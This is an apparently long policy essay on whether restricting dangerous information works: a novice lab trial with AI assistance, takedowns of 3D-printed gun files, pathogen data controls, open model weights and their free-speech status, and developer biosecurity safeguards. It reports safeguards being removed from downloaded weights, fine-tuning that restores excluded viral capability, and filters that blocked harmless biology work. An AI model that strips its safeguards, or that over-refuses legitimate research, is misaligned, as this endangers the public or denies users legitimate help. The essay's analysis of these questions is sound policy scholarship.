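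On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

The trial had far too few successes to show whether the models helped or hurt. The ratio between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them when they chose the size of the trial. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

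Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and some harm, though they put the probability of a benefit at about 85%. The people with models also got further, with a larger share of them succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

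The details are awkward for both sides. In the internet-only group, 55% managed to grow cells, as did 69% of the group with models, who got there about six days sooner. This step was expected to be difficult because people normally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot. So ordinary videos had already replaced much of a mentor's teaching, and nobody proposes taking them down.

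Far more people failed at assembling DNA, partly because they had bad information. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices couldn't tell. A later model may not make those mistakes, so this result gives little support to the view that lack of hands-on skill will always be an obstacle.

The trial gives a reasonable ceiling for how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, on average, on tasks like these, but it is weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants did most of the work with models that were already available in June 2025; GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since nobody had to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project.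 It was harder in other ways, since a real attacker could take more than eight weeks, ask somebody for help, and study in the evenings, which the rules forbade.

A later model could close the gap in the DNA task and still leave people dropping things, contaminating samples and giving up, or it could raise a success rate from 5% to 30%. We can't predict which from written tests, because the models of 2025 were already outscoring virologists on such tests while the models' users failed at the lab work.

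One other study put beginners in a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, worked with OpenAI, which supplied the models, to see whether AI could guide them through engineering bacteria to produce insulin. The study concluded that AI can raise a novice's skills in complex experiments, for good or bad purposes. However, companies have made insulin in bacteria for more than forty years, so the process is much better documented than building a virus.

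### Static files and interactive help

A gun file is static but replaces much of the skill its user would need, so restricting it could in principle work even against beginners. In the United States, such a restriction probably prevents little because the same people can get kits or ordinary guns. The decline in California suggests that controls on parts did more.

For pathogens, the value of a static file depends mostly on who downloads it. A genome or a table of measurements does almost nothing for a person who can't grow cells, but it might be the only thing missing for one of the thousands of people who could already build a virus. The scarcity of skill is therefore a poor argument against restricting the most dangerous data. Such restrictions do little to stop amateurs, whom other obstacles already stop, but the Biosecurity Data Levels were never mainly about amateurs. By contrast, hiding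 an ordinary published protocol probably achieves very little, because experts can usually find or reconstruct one and most novices fail even when they have it.

Interactive help is the only form of information that might make beginners skilled. A chatbot can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which no file can do. The laboratory evidence that this works is still thin. The 1.4-fold estimate applies to a single typical task, and nobody in the trial had to join the tasks into a complete project, so it doesn't measure how much a chatbot would raise the chance of a successful attack. But the effects on written work are much larger, and the mistakes that held novices back in 2025 look fixable. On present evidence, a government or company would do more to keep beginners out by limiting detailed coaching on a few dangerous projects than by removing papers that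 have been in libraries for years.

The evidence is weakest for people with some relevant skill, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. The large laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so we can't assume its result applies to them. They can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so a chatbot might help them much more than it helped the novices in Massachusetts. Kuhn and Palacios both worried more about experienced people than about amateurs.

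## Whether restriction still works once copies exist

Experienced people are also the most likely to find a file after someone has tried to remove it. Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, thinks removal is pointless no matter who is looking. "The files are in the public domain. You cannot take them back", he said in WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*. Many who agree with him add that trying to suppress information draws attention to it, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did. The EFF concludes that it is generally wrong as a matter of law to order one person not to publish material that is readily available elsewhere.

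Supporters of restriction answer that most potential wrongdoers aren't very determined. An extra evening of searching, or the worry of leaving a trail, may make them give up. Supporters also point out that much of the most dangerous information doesn't exist yet, so there are no copies to retrieve.

### Marginal risk

The disagreement is about marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release creates, given what people could already obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year look for a file and 900 of them would find it if a popular website posted it. The website isn't necessarily responsible for all 900, because some might have found a copy elsewhere.

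| Where the file already is | People who would find it anyway | People who find it only because of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 900 |
| On a few obscure sites | 300 | 600 |
| On several other popular sites | 890 | 10 |

In the last row, the website's owner can correctly argue that taking the file down would achieve almost nothing. The owners of the other popular sites can argue the same, but if they all took it down, only the obscure copies would be left. The EFF's rule therefore makes more sense for a court dealing with one publisher than for a legislature that can bind every publisher within its borders.

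If the item isn't public, the chance that it gets out depends on how many people hold copies. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, losing it to a thief or deciding in good faith to publish it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them lets it out within a year is about 10% with ten holders, 63% with a hundred and nearly 100% with a thousand.

The value of restriction also depends on how soon somebody else would produce the same thing. Hiding the graphite measurement from Germany was useful only because German scientists got their own measurement wrong. When a rival laboratory is six months behind, withholding a result gains six months, which helps only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

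### The Liberator before and after the 2013 letter

The Liberator files had spread widely before anyone ordered their removal. Defense Distributed counted 100,000 downloads in two days, according to Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already*, and the files were ten times as popular as any gun part it had posted before. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many people printed anything. Business Insider's *There's Potentially 100,000 People Now Printing Out Their Own Handguns* noted that the design was also on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site where the company couldn't count downloads.

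The first 100,000 downloads came from publicity about the gun itself. They happened before any censorship, so they can't show that censorship backfires, although people sometimes cite these numbers as evidence that it does.

Wilson took the files off his own servers when the State Department's letter arrived, but said that removing all the data from public access might be "an impossible standard", Smithsonian Magazine reported. The file host Mega deleted its copy, and its chief executive told NBR, a New Zealand business publication, that Mega would help identify the downloaders if a court required it. The Pirate Bay and similar services kept distributing the files, which stayed in circulation for the next five years, according to Fortune (2018). We don't know whether fewer people downloaded them after the letter, because the only publisher that had been announcing download figures had stopped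 publishing.

### What the 2018 injunction did and did not stop

After the settlement, Defense Distributed put its files back online on 27 July 2018. A federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, issued a temporary restraining order on 31 July. By then people had downloaded the files thousands of times and reposted them in "countless other places", the company's lawyer, Josh Blackman, said in the Austin American-Statesman's *3D-printer gun plans proliferate despite court action* (2018).

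The order seems to have provoked some copying. The Washington Times reported that activists were sharing links to support free speech or gun rights, or simply to defy the government. One protest site, CodeIsFreeSpeech, claimed more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads by six the next morning. Its operator said he would be shocked if hundreds of thousands of people had not obtained the files in the past 48 hours. But one person can generate many hits, and some of that traffic probably came before the order, which was less than a day old. The files were also national news that week and would have attracted many visitors without the order.

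On 27 August, Lasnik replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction that stopped the State Department from carrying out the part of the settlement that let the company post its files. The injunction did not directly bind anyone else who posted them, though those people risked breaking export law. The company could still email or mail the files within the United States, and the next day Wilson began selling them on flash drives at a suggested price of $10. He said that since he couldn't give the files away like Napster, he was happy to sell them like iTunes, according to ABA Journal's *Judge extends online ban on 3D gun blueprints*. Because of the injunction, customers who didn't look elsewhere had to pay and give a postal address instead of downloading the files for free and possibly anonymously.

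The company had argued that nine of its files were already on the internet, so more copies could do no further harm. Lasnik (2018), in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State et al*, gave four answers:

1. A file that a skilled user can dig out of the "dark or remote recesses of the internet" is harder to get than one on a well-known website.
2. Nobody had shown that the earlier postings had official approval, and without it the files were not legally in the public domain.
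3. Many of the company's files, including designs it had not yet made, were still unreleased.
4. The company's long fight to publish, and the alarm it caused among politicians and campaigners, suggested that publication would make a difference.

The first answer is plausible, but Lasnik had no figures for how many people fail to find a file once it moves somewhere obscure. The second is about legal status and has no bearing on the danger. The third is the best of the four, and the futility argument doesn't refute it, because copies of an old pistol design don't make a new rifle design public. The fourth is weak, because people also fight hard over symbols, and *Fortune* thought both sides were mainly making a stand.

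### Removals by hosting sites

Private websites began removing gun files before courts did. Thingiverse, a large library of free 3D designs, took them down after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012. Defense Distributed responded by building its own library, DEFCAD, for the designs Thingiverse had rejected, according to AIwire (2013). The Liberator debuted there a few months later.

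Thingiverse also failed to keep weapon files off its own site, where New York investigators found hundreds in 2025. The company then introduced automated detection, and a later test found that a "significant number" of the files had gone, although ABC News' *Digital design firm agrees to block 3D guns* (2025) gives no count. The Manhattan district attorney's office conceded that this would not stop the spread of ghost guns and said the goal was to make designs harder to find.

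Criminal and civil laws haven't removed gun designs from the internet either. According to the complaint that California filed against the Gatalog in 2026, more than 150 designs were available to Californians despite the state's ban. An analyst in the attorney general's office downloaded them from a California internet address without any obstacle (3D Printing Industry's *From Download to Deadly*). Some designers treat such opposition as a challenge. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes one who named his ammunition magazine design "The Everytown Mag" after the gun-control group. Another named a design after a critic and promised that it "will exist as long as the internet does".

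However, if Alex Holladay really has stopped publishing new designs for fear of liability, the threat of a lawsuit has kept new files from being released, even though it could not stop the old ones from circulating.

None of this measures friction. The closest evidence, from research on internet censorship in China, is mixed. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when the government suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, millions of users obtained software to get around the block, then used it to join other sites that had been blocked for years. But when Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software of this kind, nearly half never used it. People apparently resent losing something they already use much more than never having had it. Neither group was planning a crime, so the comparison with gun files is loose, but it suggests that a restriction works better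 if it comes before the first release.

### Old genomes and data that nobody has made yet

The 1918 influenza genome has been public since 2005. GenBank, the US archive that holds it, exchanges records daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan, and nobody knows how many laboratories keep their own copies. If the US government deleted GenBank's copy, a virologist could get the sequence from another archive or a colleague. An amateur might fail to find it but couldn't build the virus anyway. Deletion would mostly stop people who pose little danger, and every laboratory that uses the sequence for vaccines or tests would have to find another source.

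Functional data that nobody has generated yet, by contrast, have no copies, so the first holder can decide how many there will be. A rival may take years to repeat the experiments, while a competent hobbyist can probably draw a new gun part in weeks. This is why the Biosecurity Data Levels cover only new data, and why Bloomfield and colleagues want controls in place before AI developers can generally obtain such data. The secure environments they propose would keep the number of holders low even if thousands of people used the data.

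Some of the same researchers experimented with Evo 2, an open AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The researchers trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting other such sequences and at predicting which variants of the COVID virus would escape immunity. So a developer who leaves public data out of an open model can't count on the gap lasting. The experiment is also somewhat awkward for the proposal, because it suggests that published genomes that nobody can withdraw already supply part of what a dangerous model would need.

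New data could also become public if a laboratory abroad generated and posted them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, an American restriction delays the release of such data by an unknown amount of time.

### Why nobody can recall model weights

When a company hosts an AI model, the model runs on computers the company controls, and users send it questions over the internet. If someone discovers that the model gives dangerous advice, the company can retrain it, add a filter, close the user's account or switch the model off. Every user then gets the corrected version, whether they want it or not.

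A company that has released the weights can do none of this to the copies already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep running it on a computer the company can't monitor. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that open weights come with "no undo button". It adds that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

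Vetting users before giving them copies doesn't reliably stop those copies from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly as a file-sharing download. Meta's later takedown requests removed some copies, but others remained available. As with the hundred holders in the earlier example, any one recipient could leak the file. Keeping the weights on a secure computer avoids this weakness, but then the model isn't open in any useful sense.

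Released weights are less permanent than a gun file in two ways. First, the largest models need expensive hardware, so having the file isn't enough to run one. Second, a language model's marginal risk falls as more capable open models appear, even though the model itself is as dangerous as before, whereas a pistol design from 2013 still works as well as it did then.

A company that keeps its model's weights private may only delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Centre for Future Generations gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally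 dangerous. But if they were, keeping Opus 4 closed did little to reduce the risk.

### When a restriction is still worth having

A restriction burdens lawful users from the first day, because they obey it. Restriction is easiest to justify when the item is unpublished, few people hold it and nobody else is about to produce it. Some functional data meet all three conditions, and so may the weights of a model that is well ahead of its open competitors.

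A restriction on something already public needs a different defence. It has to deter people who could do harm but are easily discouraged, without burdening lawful users much. Thingiverse's removals probably pass that test. A teenager with a printer and a passing interest in guns may not look any further, and a hobbyist who wants the file can go to another site. Prison for sharing the same file is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the penalty is severe and does little to hinder access while copies are easy to find. Restricting old genomes fails the test because the people it would discourage lack the skill to use them.

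Restrictions can also stay in force after they stop being useful. After WikiLeaks published thousands of American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees not to read them on unclassified government computers, since the cables were still officially secret. Anyone else could read them, including the foreign governments they described. A law on pathogen data could avoid this by ending a restriction once the data are easy to find elsewhere. But if any leak ended the restriction automatically, one careless or defiant scientist could cancel it for everyone, so a reviewer would have to ask Lasnik's question about how hard the copy is to find.

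## Whether AI model weights are protected speech

If a government ordered a company to keep a model's unreleased weights private, the company's best argument would probably be that publishing them is speech. It couldn't argue that the order was pointless, because there would be no public copies. When Mark and Scher reviewed the cases in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or an AI model's answers are speech. Lawyers therefore argue from older disputes over encryption, DVDs and social media feeds.

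A law on AI models could restrict four different things, and some have a much better claim to protection than others.

| What the law restricts | Who or what reads it | Best argument for coverage | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | People | They are prose about ideas | Covered |
| Training code | Programmers, then computers | People write it, teach it and discuss it | Usually covered |
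| Weights | Computers | They were made from speech, and people need them to run the model | Unsettled, with the weakest claim of the four |
| Outputs | Mostly people | People have a right to receive them and to use them in their own speech | Unsettled, but covered once a person adopts them as speech |

Papers have the strongest claim to protection because people write them for other people to read. Mark and Scher think the government should be able to classify some AI research, but they accept that the First Amendment protects academic work and expect it to protect commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Training code has the next strongest claim. Engineers write it in languages such as Python, which students learn to read, so it closely resembles Bernstein's encryption program.

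Papers and code are also less useful to an attacker than weights. An attacker who has only papers and code still needs training data and a great deal of computing power to produce a large model, while one who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run it. A legislature could therefore leave papers and code, the two most protected items, unregulated without giving up much safety.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

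In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led a joint reply in favour of openness. Relying on the encryption cases, they warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment". The EFF, which represented Bernstein, has credited his case with "establishing code as speech".

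The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), an article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He thinks the encryption cases established only that code can be speech. In his view, a court must still ask whether people use a particular piece of code to express ideas to each other. Like Orin Kerr, he doesn't think something becomes speech just because people can learn from it.

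Rozenshtein argues that people distribute weights to make computers process inputs, and that they couldn't use weights to talk to each other. He prints a toy model's source code beside some sample weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or doing a sophisticated computer analysis.

He also considers the objection that weights are scientific data. Raw seismograph data are just as hard to read, and the First Amendment may protect them. He answers that scientific data describe the world, while weights mainly control what a computer does.

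Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. He doesn't expect this exception to matter much, because most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. Second, if somebody released weights to protest AI regulation, the government would have to satisfy a form of intermediate scrutiny.

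That exception may be larger than he suggests. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, and so do hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. Rozenshtein also first writes that weights function "solely" as machine-readable instructions, but later calls this their "primary" use. The difference matters because the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) excludes only "purely functional" code from First Amendment protection.

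### Weights as a collection of speech

Three months later, Lawfare published the opposite view. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argued that courts should distinguish an AI system's algorithms from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, which courts have generally let governments restrict under intermediate scrutiny. The weights are data, and in a language model they represent an enormous body of human speech.

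Developers also choose what a model learns from. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company does it with algorithms. Paradis thinks the same principle protects the choice of training texts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, so the choice gives the model's answers a point of view. He argues that if the texts and the act of choosing them are both speech, the weights deserve the same protection.

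Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read model weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, and a photograph doesn't lose its protection when a computer stores it as numbers. He concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than these formats do, and that it doesn't convey particular ideas as a sentence does, but he finds nothing in the case law that makes either fact decisive.

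The comparison with a CD is weak because a CD player plays back a recorded song, while a model produces new text that may contradict what its developer believes. The comparison with *NetChoice* is better but incomplete. Facebook's users see the posts Facebook selected, while a chatbot's users rarely see the training texts. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett wondered whether the answer might change if a platform let AI make its decisions.

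Protecting developers' choice of training texts might mean only that the government can't make that choice for them. A law that required them to remove criticism of the president from their training data would be plainly unconstitutional, and Paradis explains well why. But it doesn't follow that every file a developer makes from protected texts is protected, whatever else the file can do.

Paradis's ranking is also nearly the reverse of Mark and Scher's. They think human-written algorithms have a good claim to protection and weights a poor one. Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model gets whatever protection scientific data get, so his case for strict scrutiny wouldn't cover the biological design tools that may be most useful to skilled attackers.

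### The Third Circuit's considerations, applied to weights

The Third Circuit told judges to start with the technical nature of the code, but weights don't fit its categories well. Nobody writes them, so they aren't source code, and they aren't quite object code because they don't translate a program that somebody wrote. Mark and Scher consider object code the closest match. The Third Circuit notes that the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code in *Bernstein*, because it had no evidence about how people used it, so Mark and Scher are wrong to say that the Ninth Circuit denied it protection.

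Judges should next look at how people use the weights. Most people who download them run the model or train it further, and those uses look functional. But some researchers examine the numbers to find out how a model represents facts or makes decisions. A small model that a university posts for this purpose has a much better claim to protection than a commercial one, since it resembles the programs that Peter Junger wrote to show how computers work.

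The developer supplies the model's weights, which are numbers, to a computer, and the computer uses them to produce words for a user. Under *Corley*, supplying the weights isn't speech, but the chatbot's answers may be, because they engage the user's mind. It is less clear that the developer is the one communicating, since it doesn't know what the user will ask or what the model will answer.

The comparison between model weights and a gun file fails because they have different purposes: a computer runs a language model to produce sentences, while a printer runs a gun file to make a pistol. Mark and Scher raise this objection to their own view, writing that language models are functional, "but their function is expressive".

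The last consideration is what, if anything, the weights communicate. The numbers mean nothing to someone who reads them. A developer could follow Paradis and say that the model as a whole expresses a view of the world, but it would then have to specify that view. Developers usually disclaim what their models say instead. Google, for instance, tells business customers that Gemini's suggestions don't represent the company's views.

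An ordinary commercial release would probably fail this test as the developer's own speech, though the result is uncertain because the weights have research uses and the product is language. The developer could improve its chances by explaining in detail who studies the weights and what they learn, which is the kind of evidence Defense Distributed declined to supply.

Model weights are otherwise fairly similar to gun files. Both do nothing until a machine runs them, and most people who download them want what the machine produces. A gun file is easier to understand than model weights, since a designer can open it and see the object's shape. But it makes only one kind of object, while a general language model also writes poems and explains tax forms, so banning its weights would affect far more lawful expression. A protein-design model is more like a gun file than a chatbot is, because its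 output is a sequence for a laboratory to use.

The Supreme Court could replace this test if it takes the New Jersey case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". To benefit from a ruling that it does, AI developers would still have to show that weights are communicative.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

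If people have a right to receive a model's answers, a ban on its weights may burden that right even when the weights aren't speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, deny that this right exists for large general-purpose models. They argue that speech requires a human being who means to convey something. Black cloth is speech when someone wears it as an armband to protest a war, but not when it lies in scraps on a factory floor. A developer doesn't intend any particular answer and, they say, the model doesn't intend anything, so the user has no speech to receive.

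Atkinson and colleagues accept that the First Amendment protects what people do with a model's answer, such as publishing it. They also think that a model trained to deliver a particular message might have a better claim to protection. Because restricting answers can affect what users later say, they would require such restrictions to pass a weak form of intermediate scrutiny.

Some of Atkinson and colleagues' technical claims now look wrong, such as that AI models can't make significant innovations. That doesn't weaken their argument much, since an answer could be brilliant without anyone having intended it. The reader's interest in receiving information is a more serious problem for them. Eugene Volokh has pointed out that the Supreme Court protects Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign government may have no First Amendment rights of its own. Atkinson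 and colleagues can reply that propagandists are at least human, but a reader may learn just as much from a machine.

The best-known ruling came on 21 May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies in federal court in Florida. Garcia alleged that one of the company's chatbots caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia argued that the company had to show some intention behind the chatbot's words. The company called the words "pure speech" and said it didn't have to prove that anyone meant to convey a particular message.

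Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. She therefore left open whether the output is speech and how much protection the users' right provides. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling in its title. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls it a "punt".

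Free-speech advocates were unhappy with the ruling anyway. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said it would be unfortunate if the output weren't speech, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called Conway's analysis cursory. A company can't automatically appeal such a ruling immediately, and midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the case has since settled. The ruling binds no other court, and it concerned compensation for a death rather than a ban on releasing a model.

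Two other rulings from 2025 fit the distinction between producing an answer and using it. In May a Georgia court rejected a libel claim against OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT, applying ordinary libel law, including the constitutional limits that protect human speakers. In August a federal judge in California relied on the First Amendment to strike down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes. The people in that case wanted to post AI-generated material as their own satire, which even Atkinson and colleagues would protect.

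### Export rules and published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required a licence to export certain model weights if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, because the department judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because controlling them would achieve little.

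Under this rule, a company might have needed permission to send its weights to one trusted laboratory in India, but not to post them publicly. The export rules that complicated private sharing of the bird flu papers had the same odd result. The rule did let the government avoid the First Amendment problem, because a company that sends a confidential file to a business partner has a weaker free-speech claim than one that publishes it.

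The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. That left the general exemption for published material in place. The department has excluded ready-to-print gun files from that exemption. It could presumably try to do the same for some weights, but that would give developers a clear prior restraint to challenge.

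### The restriction most likely to survive

If a judge decides that the First Amendment covers weights, or that users' rights require the government to justify restricting them, and she follows *Corley*, she will apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show an important interest and a real harm, and its rule must reduce that harm directly without burdening much more speech than necessary. Preventing a man-made epidemic is obviously important enough, since courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation, so the case would depend on the other requirements.

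A ban on releasing any model above a certain size would be easy to enforce and content-neutral, but it would cover large models with little dangerous ability and miss small ones that specialise in biology. A licence that officials could refuse whenever they disliked a release would have the same flaw that led the court to reject the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. A ban on models that can discuss dangerous viruses would be content-based, and would probably cover any model trained on a virology textbook.

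A rule based on tested capability would have a much better chance in court. The government would name a few harmful tasks and restrict only weights that, in controlled trials, help people succeed at those tasks substantially more often than publicly available tools do. The developer could still publish its papers and code and offer the model online with safeguards. Vetted researchers could study the weights on secure computers. These alternatives matter because courts applying intermediate scrutiny consider whether people have other good ways to communicate.

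The hardest part for the government would be proving the harm. The Massachusetts trial would be weak evidence, since novices with AI models did no better on its main measure than those without. The government would need results for the model it wanted to restrict, probably from people with some laboratory training. A high score on a virology exam might persuade a judge that the danger is plausible, but not that restricting the model would reduce it.

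The judge might also choose strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think safety tests for language models could count as content-based, because testers have to read what the model writes about dangerous subjects. In *Holder*, the case about training terrorist groups, the Supreme Court refused to use intermediate scrutiny because the banned help took the form of communication. A chatbot that coaches an attacker also helps by communicating. The risk of strict scrutiny therefore seems high for language models and lower for design tools that produce sequences.

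Mark and Scher reply that a careful rule could pass even strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a narrowly tailored law doesn't have to be perfectly tailored, and in *Holder* it didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. But *Holder* involved help for particular terrorist organisations. A company that posts weights for everyone isn't working with any of them, so the case supports a release restriction less strongly than Mark and Scher suggest.

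Under strict scrutiny, the developer would also ask why the government couldn't use a milder rule. Paradis proposes prohibiting AI systems from generating certain instructions, such as how to manufacture illegal drugs. That could work when a company runs the model and can maintain its safeguards, but it works badly for open weights because any user can remove them. This may be the government's best argument, under either test, for restricting the release of weights.

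The approval procedure would need to be designed as carefully as the standard. Requiring approval before release creates a licensing system, so Mark and Scher want it to have clear criteria and the safeguards that *Freedman* required for film censorship. They cite the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as examples to follow, but worry that agencies move too slowly for AI. If review took as long as it does for a new drug, a model could lose its commercial value before the review ended, and a court might reasonably treat that delay as a ban.

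The restriction should also end when an equally capable open model becomes available, because it would then burden speech without reducing the harm much. The January 2025 export rule already included a similar comparison, though for closed weights. A release rule could base the comparison on tests of the dangerous capability itself.

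## Whether to release AI models that could help make biological weapons

A release rule based on tested capability depends on good tests. An editor can read a virology paper before printing it, but a language model has no fixed text to check. It answers follow-up questions, adapts its explanations to what the user already knows, and helps with thousands of unrelated tasks, so its developer can check only a sample of what it might say before releasing it.

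Many models now work as "agents", which use software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an agent has ever started a bioweapons project on its own. A more immediate danger is that a person could use agents to plan the work and solve problems.

### Chatbots and sequence models

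RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, much as Sandbrink did. Some of these tools produce DNA sequences instead of text. A well-known example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, released in 2025. Scientists have already used AI models to design new viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria.

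A sequence model can't give a beginner laboratory instructions, and a beginner couldn't do much with its output, so trials with novices reveal almost nothing about how dangerous it is. The danger depends on whether the model helps specialists design something worse than they could without it. Being sure of that would require making and testing the designs, which would be reckless for a human virus.

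On the other hand, nearly all the lawful users of a sequence model are scientists, so vetting them would inconvenience far fewer people than vetting all chatbot users. The distinction may become less clear as agents improve, because a language model that can use software could run a sequence model for someone who doesn't understand it.

### What a developer can do after release

| | What the developer can detect | What it can refuse | What it can correct |
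|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted with safeguards | Suspicious requests, and patterns across an account | Single requests or whole accounts | The model and its filters, for every user at once |
| Hosted for vetted users | The same, with a known person or institution behind each account | Applicants, and work outside the approved purpose | The same, and it can withdraw approval |
| Open weights | Nothing that happens on other people's computers | Nothing, once someone has a copy | Only future versions |

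Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

Anthropic hosts two versions of the same underlying model, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, but separate programs called classifiers check for risky topics and send most biology research questions to a weaker model. Mythos has looser limits, and organisations can apply to use it through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

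Fable's filters blocked a lot of harmless work at first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Whether or not that is true, the company could tighten them again within hours.

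Hosting also lets a company notice misuse. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reported that one case involved a foreign military laboratory researching a dangerous mosquito-borne virus. Military laboratories also study viruses to defend against them, and the public has only the company's account. But the company would probably never have known about these scientists if they had downloaded the model, and they may since have switched to one they could download.

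Safeguards on hosted models also fail. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The contractors were presumably less worrying than the general public, but Anthropic had believed the safeguard was in place, and it later downgraded its February assessment.

### Where developers draw the line

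In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as its first product with "High" biological capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that gives people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), Anthropic, Google and xAI also disclosed that summer that their models often exceeded human experts in biology.

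The 2021 baseline makes sense for deciding when to add safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release weights in 2026, because an attacker can already use much better tools than were available in 2021.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons.

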